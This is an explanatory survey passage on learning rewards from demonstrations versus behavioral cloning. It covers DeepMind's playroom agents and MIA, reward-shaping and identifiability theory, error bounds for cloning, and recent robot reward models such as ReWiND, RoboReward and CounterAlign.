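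The agent's reward at each step was $-\log(1-D)$. One second of video often can't show whether a task has been completed, so the reward mostly measured whether the agent looked, at that moment, like a person following the instruction. The agent also discounted future rewards steeply. With 15 actions per second and a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one second away counted about a fifth as much as an immediate one.

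In one form of practice, a second copy of the agent played the setter and gave the instructions. Early in training, this copy often gave impossible instructions, so the researchers added setter replay, which rebuilds the room from a recorded episode and replays the human setter's movements and messages while the agent acts as solver. Their best agent split its practice equally between the two forms.

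In a simpler experiment, the agent had to put a named object on a bed, and it learned from 40,498 successful human episodes with artificial instructions. When trained on the adversarial reward and auxiliary tasks without cloning, it never improved on its random starting behavior. With cloning alone, it put objects on the bed but seemed to choose them at random. Adding either the reward or the auxiliary tasks to cloning gave much better results, and the auxiliary tasks helped at least as much as the reward. Combining all three worked best.

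### How much the reward added

The full set of recordings gave the same ranking. The table shows success rates in percent. For the scripted tasks, a program gave the instruction and checked the result, and each figure is the average of three tasks. In the judged trials, the agent followed recorded human instructions that it had not trained on, and people judged from the videos whether it had succeeded.

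| Training | Scripted instructions | Scripted questions | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 21 | 35 | 20.1 |
| Cloning, auxiliary tasks | 40 | 49 | 37.3 |
| Cloning, auxiliary tasks, adversarial reward | 57 | 47 | 46.8 |
| The same with setter replay | 62 | 52 | 57.0 |
| Human solvers | 81 | 79 | over 90 |

In the judged trials, the best agent's success rate was 36.9 points higher than with cloning alone. The auxiliary tasks added 17.2 points, the adversarial reward 9.5 and setter replay 10.2. Setter replay only improves the practice episodes, and the agent learns from those only through the reward, so the gain from setter replay also depends on the reward. Together, the two added 19.7 points, slightly more than the auxiliary tasks.

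This division depends on the order in which the researchers added the parts. They added the reward second, so its 9.5 points reflect only what the auxiliary tasks had not already provided. The reward's discriminator also relied on language matching, so the 9.5 points do not measure the effect of an adversarial reward alone. The 17.2 points for the auxiliary tasks combine the effects of language matching and the task that used the simulator's object labels. The researchers trained each kind of agent only twice and evaluated the run with the better scripted scores, so small differences may be due to chance.

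The reward helped the agent move and handle objects. Success at lifting a named object rose from 13% with cloning to 55% with the auxiliary tasks and 76% with the reward. Average success on questions fell slightly when the reward was added. But two of the three question tasks were poor tests, because a cloned agent without vision correctly answered 56% of the questions about whether an object existed and 28% of the counting questions. The best agent also scored 28% on counting.

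The discriminator seems to have used the instruction to some extent. In one episode, the agent had to take a white robot and place it on the bed. The reward rose when the agent found the robot and again when it put the robot down. When the researchers changed the robot's color in the instruction and scored the same video again, most of this reward disappeared. But the room contained no robot of the new color, so the discriminator could have detected the mismatch without evaluating the agent's behavior, as with absent objects in BabyAI.

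The ranking also held in live trials, where people gave instructions to the agents directly. The best agent succeeded in 59.0% of these.

Agents trained with the reward completed more tasks than the cloned agents but were worse at predicting what people did in held-out recordings. Choosing between them by imitation error would have favored the cloned agents. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), from the same group, compared such measures across a range of agents. The rank correlation with success in live trials was 0.46 for the accuracy of action predictions and 0.64 for scripted tasks, so the scripted results are also only a rough guide.

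### The 2021 agent without the adversarial reward

In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), the group moved to the Playhouse, a simulated home with several rooms. Episodes now lasted five minutes, with about four instructions each. The recordings total 2.94 years, nearly three times the length of the 2020 recordings, and include 778,808 different instructions.

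The new agent, MIA (Multimodal Interactive Agent), learned from cloning and language matching alone. The group removed the adversarial reward and the practice that went with it, along with the task that needed the simulator's object labels. The paper says these changes simplify training and avoid privileged information, but does not report that the reward had stopped helping.

The group did not replace the reward with a new learning signal, but it did improve the network. MIA divides each image into 432 regions, compared with 30 in the earlier agent. It also looks about four times per second and plans eight movements each time. The researchers are unsure why planning this way helps. One possible reason is that successive images differ more, so the network less often sees nearly identical images paired with different actions. Success fell when they removed either the eight-step planning or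 language matching.

MIA succeeded in over 70% of live trials. The 75% in the paper's abstract is MIA's success rate as a share of the human rate, as Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) explain in *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning*, a summary of the work. Neither figure is directly comparable with the earlier agent's 59.0%, because the rooms and instructions had changed.

Training MIA on the 2020 recordings gives a fairer comparison. On the six scripted playroom tasks, it outperformed the earlier cloned agent by 20% on average, although that agent had used the simulator's labels. The earlier agent, trained with cloning and auxiliary tasks, had averaged 44.5%, so MIA would have averaged about 53% if the gain was relative, or about 65% if it was in percentage points. The adversarial reward had raised the 2020 agent's average to 52%, or 57% with setter replay. Even if MIA's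 gain was relative, its better network added at least as much as the reward had without setter replay, using the same demonstrations and no practice.

### What more data can replace

MIA's success rate in live trials also rose with the amount of training data, which the group varied from one sixteenth of the recordings to all of them. Larger networks did better too. The parts of the network that handle language overfitted even on the full dataset, which suggests that more recordings would have raised the score further.

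After this training, MIA needed little data to learn new skills. It could not follow instructions to clear a surface, because its training data did not include them. After about one hour of demonstrations, mixed with the original data, it nearly reached its best performance on this task. It had also never seen a drum, but it learned to name a drum's color and lift it from less than 12 hours of demonstrations.

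These results show that cloning can achieve much more than the small experiments in BabyAI and SUNCG suggested, but they don't show that more data makes a learned reward redundant. Without the adversarial reward, MIA performed better than the 2020 agents, but the group never tested whether adding it would improve MIA. In Abramson and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the reward's advantage on scripted instructions grew as the dataset increased from 34,000 to 548,000 episodes.

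Which approach is more practical depends on a developer's resources. The Playhouse recordings took about 52,000 hours of people's time, counting both players. The adversarial reward needed a simulator that could run up to 8,000 rooms at once. Setter replay needed one that could restore a recorded room exactly, which the researchers considered impractical for a real robot. A developer with a physical robot and money to pay demonstrators has good reason to start with cloning.

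Neither study tested a reward in an unfamiliar kind of place, because the test rooms came from the same generators as the training rooms. Cloning also copies the demonstrators' clumsiness and inattention along with their skill. The group regarded its cloned agents as a starting point for learning from feedback, which it tried in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

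## Theory of reward transfer and of cloning (2018–2025)

DeepMind's playroom agents were never tested in an unfamiliar kind of environment, so it remains unclear whether a learned reward would have helped them there. Theoretical work partly answers this question by identifying which false rewards explain a set of demonstrations as well as the true one does, and in which new environments those rewards would make an agent act wrongly. Other results bound how much worse a cloned policy can perform than its demonstrator.

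### Harmless and harmful errors

In the corridor's demonstrations, the red door was always on the left. A reward of 1 for each step left explains the demonstrations of "go to the red door" as well as a reward of 1 for each step that ends at the red door, because four steps left earn the most under either. If the doors swapped places, only the second reward would still work, because an agent trained on the first would walk to the blue door.

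Some other errors do no damage in either corridor:

| Learned reward | Red door on the left | Doors swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the red door (true reward) | Goes to red | Goes to red |
| 3 at the red door | Goes to red | Goes to red |
| 1 at the red door, plus 1 on every step | Goes to red | Goes to red |
| 1 for every step left | Goes to red | Goes to blue |
| 1 at the left end | Goes to red | Goes to blue |

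The added constant in the third row is harmless only if the agent can't change the length of the episode. If the agent could end the episode itself, as in BabyAI, an extra 1 per step would make it delay finishing, and a penalty of 1 per step could make it quit immediately.

### Potential-based shaping

A less obvious harmless change is to add the shaping term from the LC-RL experiments, $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where the potential $\Phi$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this change preserves the best policy. The reason is that the added terms cancel along any trajectory. Over $T$ steps they sum to

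$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the potential is 1 in cell 2 and 0 in cell 3. A step from cell 3 to cell 2 adds 0.9 to the reward. The step back subtracts 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so the round trip adds nothing.

If the agent acts forever, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In an episode of fixed length, this term can add more to the return for one final state than for another, unless all final states have the same potential.

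Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can make the best policy worse in some environment. Demonstrations from a single environment leave the potential undetermined. Cao and colleagues count how many reward values remain free when the demonstrator maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness. A reward for the corridor's five cells and two actions consists of ten numbers. The demonstrator's action probabilities determine only five of them, because the two probabilities in each cell sum to 1, so one number per cell remains free. Even less can be learned about the reward from a demonstrator who always takes the best action.

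A shaped reward tied to actions becomes harmful when those actions start to have different results. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives an example that amounts to a three-cell corridor. The agent starts in the middle, steps to the red door on the left or the blue door on the right, and then steps back. The true reward is +1 for each return from the red door and −1 for each return from the blue one. With $\gamma = 1$ and potentials of 1 at the red door, −1 at the blue door and 0 in the middle, shaping moves each reward one step earlier. The agent now gets +1 for stepping left, −1 for stepping right and nothing for returning.

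While the red door is on the left, storing the reward as "+1 for stepping left" doesn't change the best policy. Once the doors swap places, that reward repeatedly sends the agent to the blue door. The reward would still be correct if the software recalculated the shaping term from the place the agent reached.

### What AIRL can recover

Once GAIL's learner produces every state-action pair as often as the expert does, the best discriminator outputs ½ for all of them, and a new agent trained on that output would not learn to prefer either door. GAIL's policy, rather than its discriminator, then contains what it has learned about the task. This may be one reason LC-RL did better than GAIL in new houses.

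AIRL's learned function $f$ is still informative at that point, because it converges to the logarithm of the expert's action probability. Fu, Luo and Levine show that this equals the action's advantage, which is its long-run value minus the value of the state. The advantage is a shaped reward of the harmful kind. In the original corridor it favors steps to the left, and it would still favor them after the swap.

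AIRL therefore splits $f$ into a reward $g$ and a shaping term with potential $h$. Fu, Luo and Levine prove that $g$ then equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ the optimal value function plus a constant, under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state, and $g$ receives only the state as input.
- Each action in each state has one definite result.
- The demonstrator is optimal, and training reaches the best possible discriminator and policy.
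- All states are linked. Two states count as linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.

The first condition removes most shaping, because a function of the current state cannot depend on where the next action leads, and the last condition removes the rest. In the corridor, the agent can go from cell 2 to cell 1 or 3, and from cell 1 it can go to cell 2 or walk into the wall and stay there. Links of this kind connect all five cells.

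If the agent instead had to change cells on every step, it would alternate between odd and even cells, and no link would connect the two groups. With $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 0.9 to the reward in odd cells and subtracting 1 in even cells would not affect its behavior, because each bonus cancels the discounted penalty that follows. These false amounts would affect behavior in a new corridor where the agent can stand still. With a red door in an even cell, the learned reward would be 0 at the door and 0.9 next to it, so the agent would stop one cell short of the door.

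Cao and colleagues found the linking condition imprecise about actions. If the agent has only one action, with random results, all states may be linked, but watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward. They proved that linking is necessary and sufficient when actions have definite results, and when results are random but the actions differ enough.

Fu, Luo and Levine tested transfer in a maze whose wall moved after training, and on a simulated four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs. In the maze, only AIRL with a state-only reward reliably led a new agent to the goal. With other learned rewards, the agent tried to follow the old path, which was now blocked. On the damaged robot, a policy transferred from GAIL scored −59. An agent trained on the state-only reward scored 130, less than half the 316 scored by one trained on the true reward.

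Restricting the reward to states also lowers performance when the environment stays the same. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 when the reward could depend on actions. The discriminator can also lose the reward signal it gave to earlier versions of the policy, which makes its final reward hard for a new agent to learn from. AIRL reduces this problem by including attempts from the previous 20 rounds among the negative examples.

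### Demonstrations from several environments

Another way to remove false rewards, as the example of the swapped doors suggests, is to observe the same task in several environments. Each environment leaves its own potential undetermined, but the learned reward must fit the demonstrations from every environment. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails when one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same false one, because the two sets of demonstrations then cannot rule it out.

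Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a computable test. For two environments with $|S|$ states each, there are $2|S|$ unknowns, one per state in each environment. The experts' behavior gives a system of linear equations in these unknowns, and the system's matrix depends only on the dynamics and the discount factors. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank $2|S| - 1$. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states, the rank was always the required 35. Two experts in the same environment can also suffice if one discounts the future more heavily than the other.

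Real environments often fail this test. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if some part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. For example, if a lamp is on a timer that the robot can't affect, the robot's behavior doesn't show whether it should prefer the light on. If the learned reward wrongly favors light, this does no harm until the robot enters a house where it can reach the switch.

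For this reason, they also give a weaker condition that guarantees transfer to one particular new environment. It holds when an expert's demonstrations in that environment would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a grid world with wind, demonstrations under four wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for other patterns, even though they did not determine the reward. Restricting the possible rewards also helps. In a model of a company's investments, demonstrations from two experts could identify a reward built from three known features, but not an arbitrary one. The hand-written predicates of the early language systems gave a similar advantage.

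These results assume exact knowledge of the experts' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the results can fail badly with a finite number of demonstrations. In their example, the true reward is 1 in one of two states. The agent's actions have no effect in the first training environment and almost none in the second. The two environments pass the rank test, yet both experts are almost optimal for the exact opposite of the true reward, because their actions hardly affect which state they reach. In a third environment, where actions do matter, an agent trained on the opposite reward would go to the wrong state.

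They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle $\theta$ that measures how differently actions work in the two environments. If each expert is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal for the learned reward, an agent trained on it anywhere else loses at most an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta/2)}.$$

Halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. They also prove that a reward learned in a single environment transfers to others that are similar enough. In practice the guarantees are very loose. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the first bound includes a factor of $4^{12}$, about 17 million. Experiments with 1,000 to 1,000,000 demonstrations in a small grid world did confirm that transfer improves as the training environments become more different.

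### One reward for many houses

LC-RL follows the same principle by training one reward network on demonstrations from dozens of houses. A reward for heading left may fit the command "go to the fruit bowl" in one house but is unlikely to fit it in twenty. The network also does not take the action as input, so it cannot store a rule such as "+1 for stepping left".

Adding training houses helps only if the new houses separate the intended reward from others that fit the demonstrations. If every fruit bowl in the training houses is in a kitchen, a kitchen detector fits the demonstrations as well as a bowl detector does, and another hundred such houses won't change that. Adding one house with the bowl in the bedroom would help more. Learning a kitchen detector is harmless if the robot will work only in houses where the bowl is in the kitchen.

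The theorems don't strictly apply to this training, because they assume that all environments have the same states, while each house has its own floor plan. They also treat the reward as a table with an entry for each state. Fu and colleagues instead use a network that computes the reward from what the agent sees, so whether it scores a new view correctly depends on how the network generalizes between images. The theorems don't cover errors of this kind, such as mistaking a hat for a fruit bowl.

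Images also hide part of the state, such as which box was in front of the agent at the start. If the state includes everything the agent has seen so far, as in LangGoalIRL, AIRL's linking condition fails. Each history extends only one shorter history, so states are linked only if they continue the same history. The learned reward could therefore add credit early and remove it later without changing the best behavior in training.

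Each instruction has its own reward, so a command demonstrated in only one house has all the ambiguity of learning from a single environment. The reward network may resolve this ambiguity by applying what it learned about the same words in other commands, but none of these theorems covers that step. The theorems also assume that the reward stays the same across environments, but two people who say "go to the bed" in a house with two beds may mean different beds.

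### How a cloned policy's mistakes add up

The usual case against cloning rests on an error bound that grows with the square of the episode's length. Suppose a cloned policy differs from the expert on 0.1% of steps, measured in states the expert visits, and each step can earn a reward of up to 1. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the agent somewhere unfamiliar and it earns nothing more. In a 30-step episode, the expected loss is then at most

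$$0.001 \times (30 + 29 + \cdots + 1) = 0.47.$$

For a 300-step episode, the same calculation gives 45, so the loss can be about a hundred times as large when the episode is ten times as long. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that such losses can occur even with only three states, according to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024). If the reward is a single point for finishing the task, as in most instruction-following tests, the bound grows in proportion to the episode's length instead of its square.

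Interaction can reduce the loss if mistakes are recoverable. With DAgger, the agent also learns what to do after a mistake. In the corridor, a step the wrong way loses at most two steps' reward if the agent then acts correctly. With an error rate of 0.1% in the states the agent itself visits, the bound for 300 steps is 0.001 × 300 × 2 = 0.6 instead of 45. DAgger has no such advantage if the mistake is irreversible, such as dropping a vase. It also requires an expert to be available during training. Foster and colleagues note other work that improved the dependence on episode length through inverse reinforcement learning and interaction with the environment alone.

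### Cloning without the growth in error

Foster and colleagues then show that the square comes partly from the way theorists analyzed cloning. They study cloning with log loss, which most systems already use, and consider the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. The two behave identically until their first disagreement, so this chance is the same in the expert's episodes, where training can measure it, as in the policy's own. The policy loses reward only in episodes with a disagreement, and loses at most the full reward $R$ in each.

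For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, the result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \ \le\ \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $\hat\pi$ is the cloned policy, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. The episode's length does not appear. With a million candidate policies, a $\delta$ of 5% and a reward of 1 for success, 14,000 demonstrations bring the cloned policy within one percentage point of the expert, whether the task takes 30 steps or 3,000. If every step can earn a reward, $R$ itself grows with the length, so the loss grows in proportion to it but not to its square. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can improve on this for all sets of policies.

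The result requires that the same network choose the action at every step and that its complexity not grow with the length of the task. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the loss stayed about the same as episodes became longer. It grew in a task of closing nested brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex expert.

The theorem also requires one of the candidate policies to match the expert exactly, which is a more serious condition for language tasks. In the LC-RL experiments, the demonstrator planned with a map and the cloned policy saw only its surroundings, so no candidate policy could match the demonstrator. Under one common measure of this mismatch, the resulting loss again grows with the length of the episode. The theorem therefore does not imply that the cloned policy should have done well in those houses. It also does not imply that cloning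 needs few demonstrations, and the BabyAI results show that it can need many.

People also vary in how they perform a task. When an expert's actions are partly random, the worst-case loss shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so halving the loss takes four times as many. If every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task length, and interaction does not remove this worst case.

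Interaction can still help a great deal in some cases. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern. A cloned policy has to learn the pattern, while an agent trained with DAgger can ignore it and learn to correct its position on the second step. Something similar could happen if demonstrators approached a table from unpredictable directions but all set it the same way.

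All these bounds assume that the agent acts in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, so they don't limit how badly a cloned policy can do in a new house.

### When checking is easier than doing

Learning a reward may have an advantage even when the environment stays the same. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies language models trained on preferences, which are pairs of responses with the better one labeled. Some methods train the language model directly on these pairs. Others first train a reward model on them, then use it to score new responses from the language model. The second approach seems wasteful, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training data.

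Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes lead to the same policy if optimization is perfect and each possible reward corresponds to a possible policy. They have a related result for training on demonstrations that treats the expert's examples as good and the policy's own samples as bad. If the reward is the policy's log-probability and the loss is linear, the average update is identical to that of cloning. This is because the policy's probabilities sum to 1, so its samples contribute nothing on average. Using those samples as negative examples can therefore beat cloning only if the reward or the loss takes another form.

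In practice, when Swamy and colleagues trained models to write summaries by both routes, with the same data, starting model and optimizer, the route with a reward model produced better summaries. Giving that route nearly three times as many prompts barely improved the summaries further, so extra samples alone probably don't explain the difference.

They favor the explanation that checking a summary is simpler than writing one. The reward model can learn a simple check from limited data, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well on simple checks. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the language model.

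The fruit-bowl detector fits this explanation, since recognizing a bowl is easier than finding one. Directions such as "turn left, walk down the hallway" fit it less well, because checking them means following the whole route. Consistent with this, learned rewards in the earlier experiments beat cloning by far more in BabyAI with few demonstrations than in Room-to-Room without generated instructions. However, neither experiment tested the explanation, and the two differed in many other ways.

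Each preference pair also includes a worse response to the same prompt, which demonstrations lack. A method that learns from demonstrations has to create its own failures, and false negatives among them can spoil even a simple check. Practice is also easier for a language model than for a robot. Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each prompt, and adding a word to a text always has a known result. A robot has to try its actions in a real room, where the result is uncertain and a failed attempt may break something.

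## Robot rewards from recordings of success (2021–2026)

In GAIL, AGILE and LangGoalIRL, the examples of failure come from an agent that practices while the discriminator is learning. This practice is slow on a physical robot, so researchers began to train rewards on fixed recordings before the robot acts. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) did this with a classifier called LOReL.

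A reward trained this way cannot learn from the agent's failed attempts, and the recordings contain few failures. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot, consists almost entirely of successes. Researchers therefore derive the contrast between success and failure from the successful recordings. The table shows five ways to do this with a recording of a robot putting a cup on a plate.

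| Method | Example | What the reward model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the instruction | The same video with "open the drawer" | The score depends on the words |
| Rank earlier frames lower | The cup in the gripper scores below the cup on the plate | The score rises with progress |
| Play part of the video backward | The robot grasps the cup, then lets go of it | The score can fall again |
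| Rewrite the instruction | The same video with "put the cup upside down on the plate" | Details of the instruction matter |
| Cut the video short | The video ends with the cup in the air | A good start is not a success |

### Ranking earlier frames below later ones

Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, combined swapped instructions with ranking. Their network reads an instruction $c$ and the first $t$ frames of a video, $v_{1:t}$, and returns a score $S$. For a batch of $N$ videos with their instructions, one part of the loss is

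$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp S(v^i,c^i)}{\sum_{j}\exp S(v^i,c^j)}.$$

The loss term is small when each video scores higher with its own instruction than with the other instructions in the batch. A second term compares each instruction with all the videos.

As in BabyAI, a network can do part of this matching just by checking which objects are present. The loss therefore also penalizes every drop in the score during a successful video:

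$$\sum_{t}\max\big(0,\ S(v_{1:t},c)-S(v_{1:t+1},c)\big).$$

If the score goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.4, the penalty is 0.1. Tung and colleagues had used a similar penalty, but only between the first few and the last few frames.

Neither part of the loss trains the network on examples of a robot failing at its assigned task. Alakuijala and colleagues therefore added real failures, which they produced by replacing about 70% of the demonstrator's actions with random ones. This is easy to do in a simulator, where random actions can't damage equipment.

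They tested the reward on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. The reward model trained on 40 of the tasks, with 40 demonstrations of each and about 1,300 failures in total. New policies then trained from scratch on six other tasks, using both the learned reward and a true reward for completing the task. These policies succeeded in 72% of trials, compared with 41% for policies that had only the true reward and 59% for policies that used LOReL's reward instead. The margins of error are around 10 points, so the lead over LOReL is uncertain.

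Transfer from real robots to the simulator was weaker. A version trained on 698,000 Open X-Embodiment recordings raised average success on 25 Meta-World tasks only from 58% to 63%. In both experiments, the learned reward was added to a true one, and the comparisons did not include a cloned policy.

### Playing a success backward

A reward model trained only on rising scores may keep raising its score after the robot drops a cup. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) rewinds successful videos to teach its model to lower the score. If a video shows a gripper closing on a cup and then plays its last few frames backward, the robot seems to grasp the cup and then lose it.

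The model $R$ predicts how much of the task is complete. In a successful video of $T$ frames, the target at frame $t$ is $t/T$. If the video belongs to another instruction, the target is zero throughout. To make a failure, the method cuts a video at a random frame $i$ and appends the preceding $k$ frames in reverse order. The loss for the result is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{i}\Big(R(v_{1:t},c)-\tfrac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(R([v_{1:i},v_{i-1:i-t}],c)-\tfrac{i-t}{T}\Big)^2.$$

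For a 10-frame video cut at frame 6 and rewound by three frames, the targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

The model could also predict progress from a frame's position alone, since later frames usually show more progress. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues marked only the position of the first frame. When they marked every position, the model tracked progress in unseen demonstrations better but ranked learning agents' attempts less accurately.

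The researchers tested rewinding directly on failures, near successes and successes collected from agents at different stages of training on 17 unseen Meta-World tasks. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the correct order was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it. Training on backward video therefore helped the model judge genuine failures, at least in simulation. However, removing the paraphrased instructions from the training data lowered the correlation almost as much, to 0.62. The researchers did not report how well agents learned from a reward trained without rewinding.

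ReWiND needed few demonstrations of its own. In simulation, it trained a reward model and a starting policy on 20 tasks with five demonstrations each, and also trained the reward model on about 356,000 Open X-Embodiment recordings. The policy then practiced eight unseen tasks for 100,000 steps. Its success rate reached 79%, about twice the rate with a reward from Video-Language Critic. The rate stayed near zero for the starting policy and for a policy that practiced with only a bonus for success. The researchers had chosen these eight tasks because the starting policy already behaved reasonably on them.

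On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success across five tasks from 12% to 68%. The reward model had five demonstrations per training task and the policy had ten. Three of the five test tasks were new in some respect, such as a cluttered scene or the instruction "put the fruit-colored object in the box". With Video-Language Critic's reward, success rose only from 8% to 10%.

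These gains are measured against a starting policy trained by offline reinforcement learning, which improves a policy using only recordings, not against a cloned policy. A person also had to reset the scene and tell the robot when it had succeeded. ReWiND did not help when the starting policy confidently carried out the wrong task, partly because unlearning that behavior took too long.

### Rewriting instructions and cutting episodes short

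A randomly swapped instruction is often obviously wrong. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) used language models to write instructions that a recorded success only partly fulfills. Their reward model scores each episode from 1 (no relevant progress) to 5 (complete success). A 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement.

The pipeline starts with a successful video. GPT-5 mini, a vision-language model from OpenAI, describes the scene and plans, for each score from 1 to 4, a way the video could fall short of an instruction. A smaller language model writes the corresponding instructions, and GPT-5 mini rejects any that do not fit their scores. If the robot in the video puts a pepper in a pot, the video gets a 1 for "clean the pot on the stove" but partial credit for an instruction to put the pepper on the shelf, because the robot moved the pepper.

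The pipeline also cuts successful videos short and keeps the original instruction. The completion detector in BabyAI learned from the same kind of example but treated every unfinished demonstration as a failure. RoboReward gives unfinished episodes partial credit, which seems to make the reward easier to learn from. In simulated tests, policies learned faster from a model that predicted progress than from one that predicted only success or failure.

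The training set has 45,072 scored episodes. Of these, 7,337 come from RoboArena, a project in which people score the real successes and failures of robot policies. Lee and colleagues trained two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. On test tasks whose descriptions did not appear in training, the larger model's scores were off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.89 for the same vision-language model before this training.

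They then used the larger model as the only reward for a real robot arm on two tasks it had not been trained on. The starting policy had learned by imitation from a large collection of demonstrations. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward during practice | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
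| A person's judgment of success | 75% | 90% |

This is stronger evidence for transfer than the earlier robot results, because the model was fixed before practice began and nobody told the robot whether it had succeeded. The imitation policy almost never succeeded on these tasks, so the result applies to situations where imitation has already failed. The experiment did not include a policy cloned from new demonstrations of the two tasks, which might also have done well.

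### Discriminators for vision-language-action policies

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which add action outputs to a model pretrained on images and text. *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) trained discriminators against one such policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, using only recorded successes. Given a recorded scene and instruction, the policy proposes a short sequence of actions, which the robot never carries out. One discriminator, $D_{\text{adv}}$, learns to tell these proposals from the expert's actions.

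The other discriminator, $D_{\text{rel}}$, learns from recordings with a swapped instruction or swapped actions. To avoid both obvious mismatches and false negatives, the method picks instructions whose own recordings are somewhat similar to the current one, but not too similar. Sometimes it replaces both the instruction and the actions, and the new pair may happen to match. It treats these examples as an unlabeled mixture, with a loss like the one Xu and Denil used. The reward for actions $a$ in scene $o$ is

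$$r = (1-w)\log D_{\text{adv}}(c,o,a) + w\log D_{\text{rel}}(c,o,a),$$

where $w$ sets the balance between the two discriminators.

The policy still copies the demonstrated actions, but it gives more weight to those with a higher estimated long-run reward. Kondoh and colleagues trained it on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and tested it on altered versions of them. These are the average success rates over the four groups of tasks, in percent:

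| Training | Objects moved | Task changed | Objects look different | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 26.8 | 24.8 | 86.0 | 94.5 |
| Offline reinforcement learning without swaps | 37.5 | 31.3 | 82.3 | 96.5 |
| CounterAlign | 40.8 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 96.8 |

CounterAlign did much better than cloning when the robot had to act differently from the recordings, and somewhat worse when only the objects' appearance changed. When objects were moved, most of the gain came without swapped examples. The swaps and related additions helped more when the task changed, adding about 10 points.

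On a real robot, the average success rate over the steps of four tasks rose from 48% with cloning to 63% with a learned reward. Each task had about 100 to 500 demonstrations and only 10 test trials, in which the researchers shifted the objects. Training with the learned reward used the same recordings as cloning and did not require the usual practice on the robot.

A discriminator can also improve such a policy without taking the instruction as input. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) trained one to compare only the robot's joint positions with those of a more skilled policy. After practice in a simulator, success on one family of tasks rose from 26.2% to 76.6%. With an earlier version, whose discriminator was 99.8% accurate, the success rate was only 25.4%. That discriminator also took the actions as input, which may have made the two policies easy to tell apart.

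### How manufactured failures compare with real ones

Lee and colleagues' tests of their training data bear on whether edited successes can replace real failures. They trained the smaller RoboReward model with and without the manufactured examples and measured its average error in points, so lower is better:

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 0.845 | 0.806 |
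| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without shortened videos or rewritten instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on the manufactured failures greatly reduced the error on the whole benchmark but made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are real. Lee and colleagues conclude that real failures from a single type of robot are not enough for a general reward model. But the failures in the rest of the benchmark came from the same pipeline as the manufactured training examples, so the model may have partly learned to recognize that pipeline's output. Without the manufactured examples, every training video from outside RoboArena had a score of 5, which also taught the model to score such videos too generously. All three versions of the model were trained on RoboArena's real failures, so the test doesn't show how well manufactured failures would work alone.

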